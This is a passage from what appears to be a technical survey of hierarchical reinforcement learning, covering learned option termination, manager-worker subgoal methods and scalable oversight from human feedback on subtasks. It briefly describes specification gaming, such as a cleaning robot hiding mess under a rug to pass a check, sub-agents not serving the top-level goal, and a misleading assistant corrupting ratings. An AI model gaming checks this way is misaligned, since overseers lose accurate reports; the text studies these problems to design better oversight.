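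*The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) trains the termination function without the task reward. Options still learn how to act from the task reward, but they learn to end in as few different states as possible. The reasoning is that a high-level policy can plan more easily with an option if it knows where the option will leave the agent.

They measure this by the entropy of the final state $X_f$:

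$$H(X_f|o) = -\sum_{f}\Pr(f|o)\,\log \Pr(f|o)$$

An option that ends in each of four states equally often has an entropy of 2 bits. If it ends in one of them 97% of the time and in each of the others 1%, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. An option that always ends in the same state has zero entropy.

To reduce the entropy, the agent has to know how a change in $\beta$ at one state affects where the option ends. It learns $P_o(f|s)$, the probability that option $o$ ends in $f$ if it is now in $s$:

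$$P_o(f|s) = \beta_o(s)\,\mathbb{1}[s=f] + (1-\beta_o(s))\sum_{s'}p_o(s'|s)\,P_o(f|s')$$

The option either ends in $s$, which counts only if $s = f$, or takes another step and may end in $f$ later. The probability that this step leads to $s'$ is $p_o(s'|s)$. The equation has the same form as a Bellman equation, so the agent can learn $P_o$ with the methods it uses to learn values. The termination update compares $s$ with the states where the option would end if it continued. It raises $\beta$ in states that are common endings and lowers it in states from which the option would probably reach a more common one. A second term corrects for the state in which the option started.

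Any single final state would give zero entropy. In a small test problem, the algorithm usually settled on the state the agent visited most often, unless the initial probability of ending there was very low.

Harutyunyan and colleagues compared their method with option-critic plus a deliberation cost in the four-room grid. The goal moved among eight places every 20 episodes, and only the high-level policy's value function received its location as input. Their method's options ended in small regions, while the other method's termination probabilities tended to settle at zero or one everywhere. Their agent also learned faster in all the settings they tried.

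They then planned with the learned options and single actions together. Sets of options with more predictable endings generally gave better plans after ten rounds of value updates. The options learned with a deliberation cost were only slightly better than single actions. The new options did about as well as the better sets of hand-made options that head for random places. This is a modest standard, since even completely random options helped.

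The entropy measures how predictable an ending is and has no counterpart to Dietterich's goal condition, so an option that always ends in a useless corner scores as well as one that always ends at a door. Two options can also both score well while ending in the same place. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) addresses this by training endings for diversity instead. Its agent learns to use where an option started and ended to estimate which option was running.

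An option is also not guaranteed to end. If the probabilities of ending in each state were all zero, the formula would give an entropy of zero, the best possible score. This didn't happen in the experiments, but Harutyunyan and colleagues say that finding a general way to prevent it is an open problem.

### Whether learned endings help

Option-critic reaches the goal faster when it has more options, and researchers have often taken this as evidence that longer actions are useful. Liu and Jing, whose September 2026 paper also contains the worst-case analysis of interruption described earlier, tested this by forcing every option to end after one step. If the benefit came from longer actions, it should have disappeared. They used the four-room grid with a cost of 1 per step and a limit of 1,000 steps. The expected number of steps to the goal after training was:

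| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned endings | 962.5 | 821.4 | 377.2 | 117.4 |
| Every option ends after one step | 963.2 | 822.3 | 384.4 | 122.5 |

The two versions improve almost equally. But with the original reward, which the agent receives only at the goal, learned endings reduced the number of steps during training by 12–24% with two options, made little difference with four, and increased it by 11–37% with eight.

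They trace the benefit of extra options to a flaw in how each option learns. In the original settings, an option's policy commits almost at once to the first action that looks good in a state. It then hardly ever tries another, so it can't correct a mistake. In one version of the grid, about 59% of states in a typical option were stuck on a wrong action, however many options there were. But different options were stuck in different states, so the share of states in which every option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight.

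If this explanation is right, fixing the flaw should make the extra options unnecessary. Liu and Jing trained agents for 500 episodes, then continued training two copies of each, one of which took a random action 10% of the time. In tests without these random actions, the single-option agents that had explored this way needed 55 steps on average, compared with 307 for those that hadn't, and all 350 runs improved. Agents with eight options and no extra exploration needed 56 steps, about the same as the single-option agents that had explored.

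This is strong evidence against one explanation of option-critic's results, but it comes from one floor plan. In two continuous versions with neural networks, exploration again made one option sufficient, but the effect of learned endings was unclear. Liu and Jing also call the deliberation cost and the termination critic stopgaps, but test neither. That seems fair for the deliberation cost, which only offsets the pressure to end, but less so for the termination critic, whose endings don't depend on the return. They acknowledge that both methods change the objective and leave open whether either can be shown to help.

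### Penalising unpredictable rewards

Even when options learn from the task reward alone, a designer can influence how they behave along the way. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Safe option-critic*, add a penalty for unpredictable outcomes. They measure unpredictability with the temporal-difference error $\delta$, which is the gap between the value the agent expected and the reward plus next value it actually found. If the agent starts in state $s_0$ with option $o_0$, the training objective becomes

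$$Q(s_0,o_0) - \psi\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2],$$

where $\psi$ sets the weight of the penalty. Once the agent's values are right, $\delta$ averages zero and its square measures variance. The penalty changes only the policies inside the options. In their derivation it drops out of the termination gradient, so an option still ends where another has a higher expected return, whether or not the other is riskier.

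The first test was a four-room grid with a "frozen" patch on one of two routes to the goal. Rewards in the patch averaged zero, as on normal squares, but had a standard deviation of 15. The reward for reaching the goal was 50. Ordinary option-critic used both routes about equally. With $\psi = 0.1$, the agent mostly avoided the patch, and its returns varied less over 50 trials. The results were similar in a continuous world with an unpredictable puddle in the middle.

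They also tested three Atari games, using the deliberation-cost version of option-critic as the baseline. The table gives average scores for the best penalty in each game, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Game | No penalty | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 2,285 (757) | 2,711 (599) |
| Amidar | 761 (204) | 925 (212) |
| Q*bert | 16,881 (6,107) | 17,642 (3,347) |

The average score rose in all three games, and the spread fell in two. The best penalty was 0.05 in Q*bert and 0.10 in the other two. In Q*bert, a penalty of 0.15 lowered the average to 1,478. Jain and colleagues found that agents with very high penalties avoid risk so strongly that they hardly explore. The comparison somewhat favors the method because the researchers picked the best of four penalties for each game, although they also tuned the baseline's exploration.

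"Safe" here means predictable. The method penalizes variance, so it penalizes an action that sometimes brings an unexpectedly high reward but not one that always causes the same damage. It can therefore help where danger makes rewards erratic, but the task reward still has to discourage reliably bad outcomes.

### Setting a target state

A system can learn what a subtask should achieve instead of when it ends. According to *Discovering Temporal Structure*, much of the research on learning options involves finding suitable pseudo-rewards and then using them to train the options' policies. One approach revives Dayan and Hinton's feudal learning. A high-level policy, the manager, chooses a subgoal, and a low-level policy, the worker, earns a pseudo-reward for getting closer to it.

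Nachum and colleagues built a simple system of this kind, called HIRO, and used it to control a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". In some tasks the ant has to find its way through a maze, and in others push a block aside or use one as a bridge. The manager and the worker are separate neural networks.

Every $c$ steps, the manager looks at the state $s_t$ and chooses a subgoal $g_t$, the change in position it wants. This covers the joints as well as the body, so a subgoal is a complete pose for the robot at some distance from where it is now. Between the manager's decisions, a fixed rule updates the subgoal to keep the target in the same place:

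$$g_{t+1} = s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$$

If the robot is at position 3 and the subgoal is +5, the target is position 8. After the robot moves to 4, the subgoal becomes +4. At each step, the worker's pseudo-reward is the negative distance to the target:

$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}\rVert$$

In the example, the first move brings a pseudo-reward of −4. The manager learns from the task reward summed over the $c$ steps. The worker doesn't receive that reward.

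Unlike MAXQ, HIRO gives its pseudo-reward at every step, so the worker can start learning to move towards targets before the agent has solved the task. Nachum and colleagues also use the robot's raw positions as subgoals, while earlier systems had to learn a representation first. They report that this substantially improved learning.

Rewards that are always negative normally encourage an agent to end early. The HIRO worker can't end early, because its target changes only on a fixed schedule. Its training updates also leave out the change, since each one carries the old target forward to the next step. The worker therefore learns to reach a target quickly and stay there.

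### When the worker keeps changing

The manager learns from the results of its subgoals, but those results depend on the worker, which is also learning. Early in training, the manager may set a subgoal of moving five metres north, and the worker may move the robot one metre east. A thousand episodes later, the same subgoal takes the robot five metres north, so the record of the earlier attempt no longer reflects what the subgoal does. A similar difficulty arises when an orchestrator model and its subagents train together.

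In MAXQ-Q, the resulting error shrinks as the lower subtasks settle. A learner can also use only fresh experience, as earlier manager-worker systems generally did, but then it needs far more of it. HIRO keeps the old records and corrects them. For each one, it looks for the subgoal that would make the present worker most likely to take the actions that the old worker took. For the recorded actions $a_i$ and a candidate subgoal $\tilde g$, it calculates the score

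$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i - \mu^{lo}(s_i,\tilde g_i)\rVert^2,$$

where $\mu^{lo}(s_i,\tilde g_i)$ is the action the present worker would choose. The score is highest when those actions are close to the recorded ones.

HIRO compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the actual change of position, and eight random variations around that change. The best one replaces the original subgoal in the record. In the example, "one metre east" is probably the best candidate, so the manager learns what happens when it sets that subgoal. The states and task rewards in the record stay the same, because they really happened.

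This is an approximation, and even the best of the ten candidates fits badly if the old worker acted in a way that no subgoal would produce in the current worker. Still, Nachum and colleagues report that HIRO learned its tasks from a few million steps, equivalent to a few days of real time, and clearly outperformed earlier hierarchical methods.

### Directions, reachable subgoals and imagined runs

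*FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) came before HIRO and uses directions as subgoals instead of places. Its manager works in a learned representation of the state, and the worker earns a pseudo-reward for moving the representation in the requested direction. A worker can more reliably shift the state in some direction than reach an arbitrary point, and the same direction can be useful in many places. The manager sets a new direction at every step, and the worker follows a combination of the last $c$ of them, so its instructions change gradually. The manager's update, as *Discovering Temporal Structure* gives it, is

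$$\nabla d_{\cos}(s_{t+c}-s_t,\,g_t)\,\bigl(Q(s_t,g_t)-V(s_t)\bigr),$$

where $d_{\cos}$ measures how closely two directions agree. If things went better than expected, the manager shifts its subgoal towards the direction in which the state actually moved, and if they went worse, away from it. A direction has no point of arrival, so a subtask of this kind can't succeed and end.

Hierarchical actor-critic, from *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017), uses places as subgoals and ends a subtask when the agent arrives. Each level gets up to $H$ attempts to reach its subgoal. A level also stops if the agent reaches a subgoal set at a higher level, much like the inherited termination conditions in Dietterich's corridor maze. Because the worker's behavior changes as it learns, the method replaces the requested subgoal in the manager's record with the state the worker actually reached.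 The manager then learns as if the worker always reached the subgoal it was given.

These corrected records contain only subgoals that the worker reached, so the manager can't learn from them which subgoals are out of reach. The method therefore tests some subgoals by letting the worker try without exploration noise, and penalizes the manager for choosing a subgoal that the worker then misses. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) found these techniques effective and adopted them. HIRO has no such penalty and has less need of one, because its distance reward still guides the worker towards a target that is too far away. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two ways of correcting records in a U-shaped ant maze. Both sped up learning compared with no correction,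 and HIRO's did better.

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, which learns from camera images. Director first trains a world model, a network that compresses each image and predicts what will happen next. The manager and the worker then train on sequences that the model generates. Since these sequences always use the current worker, the manager doesn't need to correct old records in the same way, but it depends on the model's accuracy. The manager picks its subgoals from a compact learned code and receives the task reward plus a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The model can also turn a subgoal back into an image, so a person can see which state the manager has chosen.

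### What a fixed interval solves and costs

HIRO and Director both choose a new subgoal after a fixed number of steps, which rules out the one-step options that option-critic tends to produce. With an interval of ten steps, the manager makes 100 decisions in a 1,000-step episode, however inaccurate its value estimates are. Because all subtasks are the same length, the manager also can't make a distant disaster count for less by choosing shorter ones.

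A fixed interval ends each subtask regardless of what is happening. If the interval is ten steps, a worker that reaches its subgoal after three has to wait for seven more, and one that needs twelve gets a new subgoal just before it arrives. If the situation changes right after a decision, as when the taxi's passenger changes destination, the manager can't respond until the interval is over. A shorter interval reduces these delays but gives the manager more decisions to learn. Hierarchical actor-critic avoids the waiting by ending a subtask when the worker reaches its subgoal, or after $H$ steps if it doesn't, but this requires a rule for how close counts as reaching it.

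Recent systems still differ in when they change the subgoal, but *S3* and *Strict Subgoal Execution* both use a rule to end each subgoal and learn only which subgoal to choose.

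## Training a hierarchy from human feedback on short subtasks

In the simulated tasks described so far, a program computes the task reward. Many useful tasks have no such program, so a person has to judge the result. This is practical for a paragraph, but judging a book takes days, and training may need thousands of judgements. A hierarchy can avoid this problem if people can judge the subtasks instead.

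*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of training an agent when its real objective takes too long to evaluate in every training run. In the paper's example, a robot cleans an office, and its real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Checking whether any dirt is visible is quicker, but the robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug.

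### The 2016 proposal

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests hierarchical reinforcement learning as one approach to training agents when human feedback is limited. A top-level agent makes decisions that take a long time to carry out, and it receives rewards only on that timescale. It gives each sub-agent a synthetic reward for carrying out a decision correctly.

The top-level agent may be able to learn from very few human rewards, because it doesn't have to learn how to carry out its decisions. The sub-agents still get frequent feedback, because their synthetic rewards, or pseudo-rewards, require no human time. This arrangement resembles Dayan and Hinton's managers and sub-managers.

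In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues warn that sub-agents may act in ways that don't serve the top-level agent's real goals, just as the top-level agent may not serve the human's. In Dietterich's corridor maze, for example, the ExitHall subtask earned its full pseudo-reward when the agent stepped back into the intersection it had just left. A person who judges only the final result would see that something went wrong but not in which subtask. Amodei and colleagues called the approach particularly promising in 2016 but gave no algorithm or experiment for it.

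### Feedback with a size limit

*A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Yan and Lipton, 2024) builds a formal model in which people judge individual subtasks, and proves how well an agent can learn in it. Their example is an agent that writes a long argumentative essay. A high-level policy chooses the arguments, and low-level policies write them out.

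The high-level policy makes $H_h$ choices per episode, and each starts a subtask of exactly $H_l$ steps, so an episode has $H_h H_l$ steps. The designer supplies a goal function $g(s,a)$, which gives the state in which the subtask should end when the high-level policy chooses $a$ in state $s$. For example, if $s$ is an unfinished essay and $a$ is "add an argument about cost", then $g(s,a)$ is the essay with that argument added.

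People can give reliable feedback only on sequences of at most $\max(H_h,H_l)$ steps. If an essay has ten arguments of 100 words each, a person can judge one 100-word passage or the list of ten arguments, but not all 1,000 words. With two levels, someone who can judge 100 steps could supervise a task of up to 10,000 steps.

The model also assumes that every subtask has at least one policy that always reaches its subgoal. For each subtask, the agent should learn the policy with the highest return among those that always reach the subgoal. It should then learn the best high-level policy given these subtask policies. As with recursive optimality, the result can be worse than the best policy the hierarchy allows.

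### A reward that makes subtasks end in the right place

Training a low-level policy to maximise the sum of a person's word ratings ignores where the subtask ends. Suppose a person rates each word of a ten-passage essay from 0 to 1. If the first passage scores 90 points but leaves the essay at a dead end, the other nine score nothing and the total is 90. If the first passage scores 70 and reaches its subgoal, each of the other nine can also score 70, for a total of 700. Maximising the ratings for the first passage alone would select the dead end.

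Yan and Lipton therefore add a pseudo-reward, a bonus for reaching the subgoal:

$$r_l(s',a') = r(s',a') + \kappa\,\mathbb{1}[\text{last step of the subtask and } s' = g(s,a)]$$

Here $r$ is the person's rating, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The bonus is $\kappa = \max(2H_hH_l,\,C)$, where $C$ is large enough that the best policy for the combined reward always reaches the subgoal.

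With $\kappa$ at its minimum of 2,000 in the example, the passages now score 90 and 2,070. A policy that misses its subgoal 1% of the time loses 20 points on average. Above 5%, the average loss exceeds the 100 points that a perfect passage could earn.

A reward given only for reaching the goal, as in many goal-based methods, would cause the opposite problem, because any passage that made the argument would score the same, however badly written.

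Since every subtask lasts $H_l$ steps, a bonus of $\kappa$ at the subgoal has the same effect as a penalty of $\kappa$ everywhere else. The design is therefore a version of Dietterich's goal condition with a fixed penalty. The fixed length prevents a large penalty from keeping a subtask running forever. A large penalty does slow learning, because it widens the range of possible returns and the algorithm has to allow for more uncertainty.

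### Learning from ratings

The algorithm for numerical ratings, Hier-UCB-VI, is optimistic. For each subtask, it calculates an upper confidence bound (UCB), the highest return that is still plausible given the ratings so far, and acts as if this were the true return. The agent then either earns that high return or collects new ratings that lower the estimate.

To calculate the bound, the algorithm uses the regret of the learner inside the subtask. Regret is the total reward lost by not having followed the best policy from the start. After $n$ attempts it is

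$$R_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[r(\pi^*) - r(\pi_i)\right] + \kappa\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(\text{attempt } i \text{ misses the subgoal}),$$

where $r(\pi^*)$ is the expected rating total of the best policy that always reaches the subgoal, and $r(\pi_i)$ is that of the policy used in attempt $i$. Many standard learning algorithms come with a proven upper limit on their regret, $UB(R_n)$. Solving for $r(\pi^*)$ and replacing the expected values by what actually happened gives

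$$r(\pi^*) \le \bar r_n + \frac{UB(R_n) + \beta\sqrt n}{n} - \kappa\,\frac{m}{n},$$

where $\bar r_n$ is the average rating total, $m$ is the number of misses, and $\beta$ allows for chance. The inequality holds with high probability. The last term is negative because misses use up part of the regret limit: if the learner has missed often, its regret limit leaves less room for low ratings as well.

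In each episode, the algorithm then goes through these steps:

1. It plans backwards from the last choice to the first. The value of choosing $a$ in state $s$ is the upper bound for that subtask plus the value of continuing from $g(s,a)$. No value can exceed $H_hH_l$, and untried subtasks start at that maximum.
2. The high-level policy picks the choice with the highest value, and the subtask's current policy runs for $H_l$ steps.
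3. A person rates those steps.
4. The subtask's learner updates its policy from the ratings and from whether the subtask reached its subgoal. The high-level policy receives the sum of the ratings.
5. The high-level policy makes its next choice from wherever the subtask actually ended.

At the high level, the algorithm always plans as if the subtask will reach its subgoal. This assumption is often wrong early in training, but it means the algorithm doesn't have to estimate transitions that change whenever a low-level policy improves. HIRO corrects old records to deal with the same changes. As in MAXQ, the bonus $\kappa$ trains only the subtask and doesn't count towards the high-level reward.

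The passage ratings are on a common scale, so the algorithm can add them up without anyone having to judge the whole essay.

### How the errors add up

Yan and Lipton prove that, with high probability, the regret of the whole hierarchy over $K$ episodes is at most

$$\tilde O\left(\sum_{(s,a)}\left[UB\!\left(R_{N(s,a)}\right) + H_hH_l\sqrt{N(s,a)}\right]\right).$$

The sum runs over the different subtasks, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has run each one. Subtasks that work the same way, like identical rooms in a maze, count as one if the designer knows they match. The first term is what the agent loses while it learns a subtask. The second term accounts for chance, and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms.

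Mistakes in different subtasks therefore add up rather than multiply. The proof divides the loss from each subtask into the gap between its estimated and actual ratings, the later reward lost by missing the subgoal, and the error in a high-level plan that assumed the subgoal would be reached. A further term, due to chance, averages zero. If a subtask misses its subgoal with probability $p$, each of the last two losses is at most $pH_hH_l$, so together they are at most $2pH_hH_l$. $\kappa$ has a factor of 2 so that the term $\kappa p$, which is already included in the subtask's own regret, is at least this large.

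For a standard learner called UCB-VI, the bound becomes

$$\tilde O\left(\left[H_l^{3/2}\sqrt{S_lA} + H_hH_l\right]\sqrt{M H_h K}\right),$$

where $S_l$ is the largest number of states in any subtask, $A$ is the number of single actions and $M$ is the number of different subtasks. Total regret grows with $\sqrt K$, so the average loss per episode shrinks with $1/\sqrt K$, and halving it takes four times as many episodes.

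The bound compares well with that of flat UCB-VI if the task consists of many copies of a few small subtasks. Essays fit this condition poorly. If the state is the text so far, almost every passage starts from a state the agent has never seen, so it runs each subtask about once. The sum then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, and the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. The learner would need some way to treat similar beginnings as equivalent. Yan and Lipton point out that their result also works with learners that exploit known structure, but they don't develop one for text.

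### When people can only compare

People often find it easier to say which of two passages is better than to give either a number. Yan and Lipton also analyse this kind of feedback, using a linear reward. A known function $\phi$ describes a piece of behaviour by a list of features, such as clarity or length, and its reward is $\theta^*\!\cdot\phi$, where the weights $\theta^*$ are unknown. The probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

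$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\bigl(\theta^*\!\cdot(\phi(\tau_1)-\phi(\tau_2))\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. If the two are equally good, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as the first gets better.

Comparisons within a subtask are no longer enough. Someone can compare two versions of an argument about cost, and two versions of an argument about fairness, without revealing which argument makes the better essay. To prove this, Yan and Lipton give every attempt at the first subtask the extra features (1, 0) and every attempt at the second the extra features (0, 1). These features cancel out when two attempts at the same subtask are compared. Of the two extra features, only the first has weight in one world, and only the second in another. The comparisons look identical in both worlds, so any deterministic learner must choose the wrong subtask in one of them,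 no matter how many comparisons it has seen.

So people also have to compare high-level plans, for instance two lists of arguments. To do that, they need some idea of how well the agent will carry out each item. They could judge the plan by the agent's current abilities or imagine that it carries out every item perfectly. With $N_l$ low-level and $N_h$ high-level comparisons, the proven limits on the final loss shrink at these rates:

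| Feedback | Rate | What the person must know |
|---|---|---|
| low-level only, where that is enough | $N_l^{-1/2}$ | only the two attempts |
| both levels, current abilities | $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$ | how well the agent performs each subtask now |
| both levels, perfect execution | $N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$ | what a perfect version would be like |

Imagining perfect execution is easier but needs more data. To halve the part of the loss that depends on $N_l$, the agent needs 16 times as many low-level comparisons, rather than four times as many. The judgements are also biased, because they refer to an essay the agent can't yet write. Collecting more judgements doesn't remove this bias, which shrinks only as the low-level policies get closer to perfect.

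### Choosing the questions

The algorithm for comparisons, Hier-REGIME, tries to ask about differences it knows least about. It predicts the features of each policy with an approximate simulator of the environment. For two policies whose predicted features differ by $x$, it calculates

$$\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma^{-1}x}, \qquad \Sigma = \lambda I + \sum_j x_jx_j^\top,$$

where the $x_j$ are the differences from earlier questions and $\lambda$ is a small positive constant. It then asks about the pair with the highest score. Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and the algorithm has asked 99 questions about pairs that differ by 1 in the first feature only. Another such pair scores 0.1, and a pair that differs by 1 in the second feature scores 1, so the next question is about the second feature.

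The algorithm first collects human answers to all the low-level questions, uses them to estimate the weights, and trains the low-level policies on those weights. It then fixes these policies, chooses pairs of high-level policies in the same way, collects comparisons of their plans, and trains the final high-level policy. Because the low-level policies no longer change, a person who judges plans by those policies' current abilities has to learn the abilities only once.

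Yan and Lipton note that high-level questions are unnecessary if the low-level ones already cover every difference that matters between plans. Their published algorithm seems to make this fairly easy, because it searches the policies of all subtasks together for low-level pairs and could pair an argument about cost with one about fairness. If a person can compare those two arguments, Yan and Lipton's counterexample no longer works. So the need for high-level feedback depends partly on whether people can compare short pieces of different kinds.

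Reaching the subgoal is one of the features, and its weight must be at least $\kappa$. The paper assumes that instructions to the person can make this weight as large as necessary. In the essay example, someone comparing two passages would have to treat missing the subgoal as far worse than any difference in quality.

Such a large weight also weakens the guarantee. The bound on the error in the estimated weights contains the factor

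$$\frac1\gamma = 2 + e^{2LB} + e^{-2LB},$$

where $B$ is the largest possible length of the weight vector and $L$ is the largest difference in features. Since $\kappa$ is one of the weights, $B$ is at least $2H_hH_l$. For only two subtasks of two steps each, that is 8, and with $L = 1$ the factor is already about 8.9 million. When one attempt is far better than the other, people almost always choose it, so their answers reveal very little about the size of the gap. The factor comes from a worst-case calculation, and a real learner might need much less data, but the rates in the table say little about how many comparisons a person would have to make.

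*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) addresses this kind of problem by choosing which questions to ask, without a hierarchy. It shows that some optimistic methods collect comparisons that leave the most important differences uncertain. Its own method collects comparisons about differences that could change which policy is best. The paper reports the first regret bound for online learning from comparisons that is polynomial in every model parameter, but its model covers single decisions rather than sequences.

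### Who supplies the subgoals

The guarantees compare the agent with the best policy for the given goal function, so they don't help if the subgoals are bad. In the two-door maze, suppose the designer lists only the lower door as a subgoal. The robot would learn to reach the goal in nine moves instead of seven, but its regret would still be zero. Yan and Lipton acknowledge this limit and leave learning good goal functions to future work. They argue that people often already know suitable subgoals, as when they write essays from outlines or build programs from helper functions.

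As a partial remedy, a designer with several candidate goal functions can treat the choice among them as another learning problem and use the regret bounds to decide which to try next. The agent then does nearly as well as it would with the best candidate, but someone still has to supply a good one.

The assumption that some policy always reaches the subgoal is also strict. It rules out the fickle taxi, whose moves sometimes slip to one side, because no policy can guarantee that the taxi will be on a given square after a fixed number of steps. For an essay, the subgoal under the formula would be one exact final text, although many texts would make the same argument. In practice, someone would have to judge whether the passage reached its subgoal, and the model leaves out the effort and possible errors involved in that judgement.

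The project page *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* proposes training a model to choose the subtasks. The model earns a reward when the combined answer is correct, and a weaker language model must be able to do each subtask. The learned choice of subtasks replaces the designer's goal function, but training it requires a way to check the final answer. Another of the project's research questions is whether good behaviour on every subtask carries over to the whole task.

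### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yan and Lipton's model defines the task reward as the sum of the rewards for single steps, so good parts make a good whole. The theorem shows how to learn from ratings of the parts under this assumption. The assumption might fail when two well-written passages contradict each other or two correct helper functions use different units.

A sum of step rewards can account for problems that depend on earlier steps if the state contains everything relevant. The second passage can then get a low rating because of what the first one said. But the rater has to remember the earlier passages, which add up to 900 words by the tenth. The model limits the number of steps to be judged, but not how much earlier work the rater must know to judge them. Feedback on short subtasks is therefore enough when each one can be judged from a brief summary of what came before.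 This is similar to the condition under which a MAXQ subtask can ignore part of the state.

Other theoretical work studies feedback on complete episodes, without dividing the task. Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, prove that the average loss shrinks towards zero when people give each episode one score. Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, prove a similar result for comparisons of episodes. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) allows rewards that depend on the whole episode and can't be written as a sum of step rewards, and it bounds the regret when labels differ from those of an ideal judge. An agent can therefore learn from judgements of whole episodes if people can make them reliably enough.

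Whether people can judge whole tasks may be mostly a matter of cost. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, an online essay, treats the difficulty as getting too few labels for the budget, or getting them too late. The discussion around it raises the possibility that larger models will learn from fewer examples, in which case it could be best to buy a small number of expensive judgements, such as those of someone who reads whole essays. Yan and Lipton's fixed limit suits work that a person can't judge at any reasonable price.

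Their paper reports no experiments, so it doesn't show how well the method works with neural networks or real people. The nearest evidence comes from mathematics. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Lightman and colleagues found that feedback on each step of a model's reasoning worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer alone. This supports judging work in short pieces, but a proof step is easier to judge on its own than a passage in an essay, and the model had no separate high-level policy.

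### Judging the whole with trained assistants

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed dividing the judgement instead of the task. In reward modelling, a network learns from a person's feedback to predict how highly the person would rate an outcome, and an agent trains on those predictions. In recursive reward modelling, an agent trained this way helps the person judge the next, more capable agent, which can then help judge the one after it.

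One example is an agent that writes a fantasy novel. Reading each draft would take a person too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the spelling, describe how the characters develop and assess the style. The person uses these reports to judge the novel. Each assistant also learns from human feedback, and its task is easier than writing the novel.

The author doesn't need subgoals or fixed endpoints for subtasks, and can plan the novel in any way. An assistant can also look at something that runs through the whole book, such as a character's development, which nobody could judge from a single chapter. But the person now depends on reports from other trained agents, whereas in Yan and Lipton's model the person sees the passage directly.

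The method relies on results being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues think this is true of many tasks, but not of yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer can be as hard as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

Someone also has to divide the judgement into parts that together cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks whether the plot is original, the author can copy one without losing any reward. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose how to divide the judgement and another point out what is missing, though the person would still have to recognise a valid criticism.

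The two approaches can work together. Leike and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of reward models that matches the hierarchy of policies. Feedback on spelling, fluency and tone would train the lower level, and feedback on plot and characters would train the higher one. Yan and Lipton's result for comparisons gives a reason to collect both kinds of feedback. They also suggest that people could use AI assistance to learn how well the low-level policies currently perform.

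Leike and colleagues left open whether an assistant's mistakes lead to larger ones in the agent it helps to judge. Yan and Lipton present their additive bound as an answer to this concern, but the bound covers mistakes by low-level policies and assumes that the ratings correctly reflect the reward. A misleading assistant would corrupt the ratings, and the bound doesn't limit the resulting damage.

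*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) models a chain in which a trusted system oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The paper uses four games, including debate and finding hidden flaws in code, to estimate how the chance of successful oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two systems. It then calculates how many levels give the best overall chance of success. Extra levels make each difference smaller but add more steps that can fail. If three steps each independently succeed 90% of the time and all must succeed, the chain succeeds about 73% of the time.

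In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better on the test tasks than they did alone, and better than the model did alone. The experiment covered one round of assistance, so it didn't test whether mistakes grow when each assistant helps to train the next.

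## Human checks and stops at subtask boundaries

Ratings of short pieces of work, like those in Yan and Lipton's model, reach the agent after it has acted. A person may also want to approve work before it starts or stop it halfway, and subtasks make this easier. When the taxi is about to run Navigate(red), an overseer can see its destination and refuse. Without a hierarchy, the overseer sees only "North" and has to guess what the move is for. When Navigate returns, the overseer can check the result against a stated condition, that the taxi is on the red square.

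### Checking the choice, then the outcome

Le, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, use subtask boundaries to save an expert's time. In one example, an agent has to leave a building by going to the elevator, taking it down and walking out. It is much easier to see whether the agent has reached the elevator than to say what it should have done at every step on the way.

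Their method builds on DAgger, in which the agent acts, an expert gives the right action for every state the agent got into, and the agent trains on these corrections. An agent that only copies demonstrations has no such help when a mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrations never went. The hierarchical version starts with some demonstrations and then repeats these steps:

1. The agent attempts the whole task, choosing subtasks and carrying them out.
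2. The expert checks whether the agent achieved the overall goal. If it did, the expert has nothing more to do in this episode.
3. If it didn't, the expert names the right subtask for each point where the agent chose one.
4. The expert goes through the run from the beginning and checks whether each subtask succeeded, but only for as long as the agent's choices of subtask were right.
5. At the first subtask that failed, the expert gives the correct action for every step inside it.
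6. The high-level policy trains on the labels from step 3, and the low-level policy for the failed subtask trains on those from step 5.

Suppose the robot reaches the elevator, presses the wrong buttons and then wanders around the corridor. The expert labels only the button-pressing, because the robot has already mastered the walk to the elevator and would not have wandered around the corridor if it had pressed the right buttons.

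The procedure assumes that if the agent chooses every subtask correctly and each one passes its check, the whole task succeeds. The agent doesn't have to carry out a subtask the way the expert would.

### The labelling effort saved

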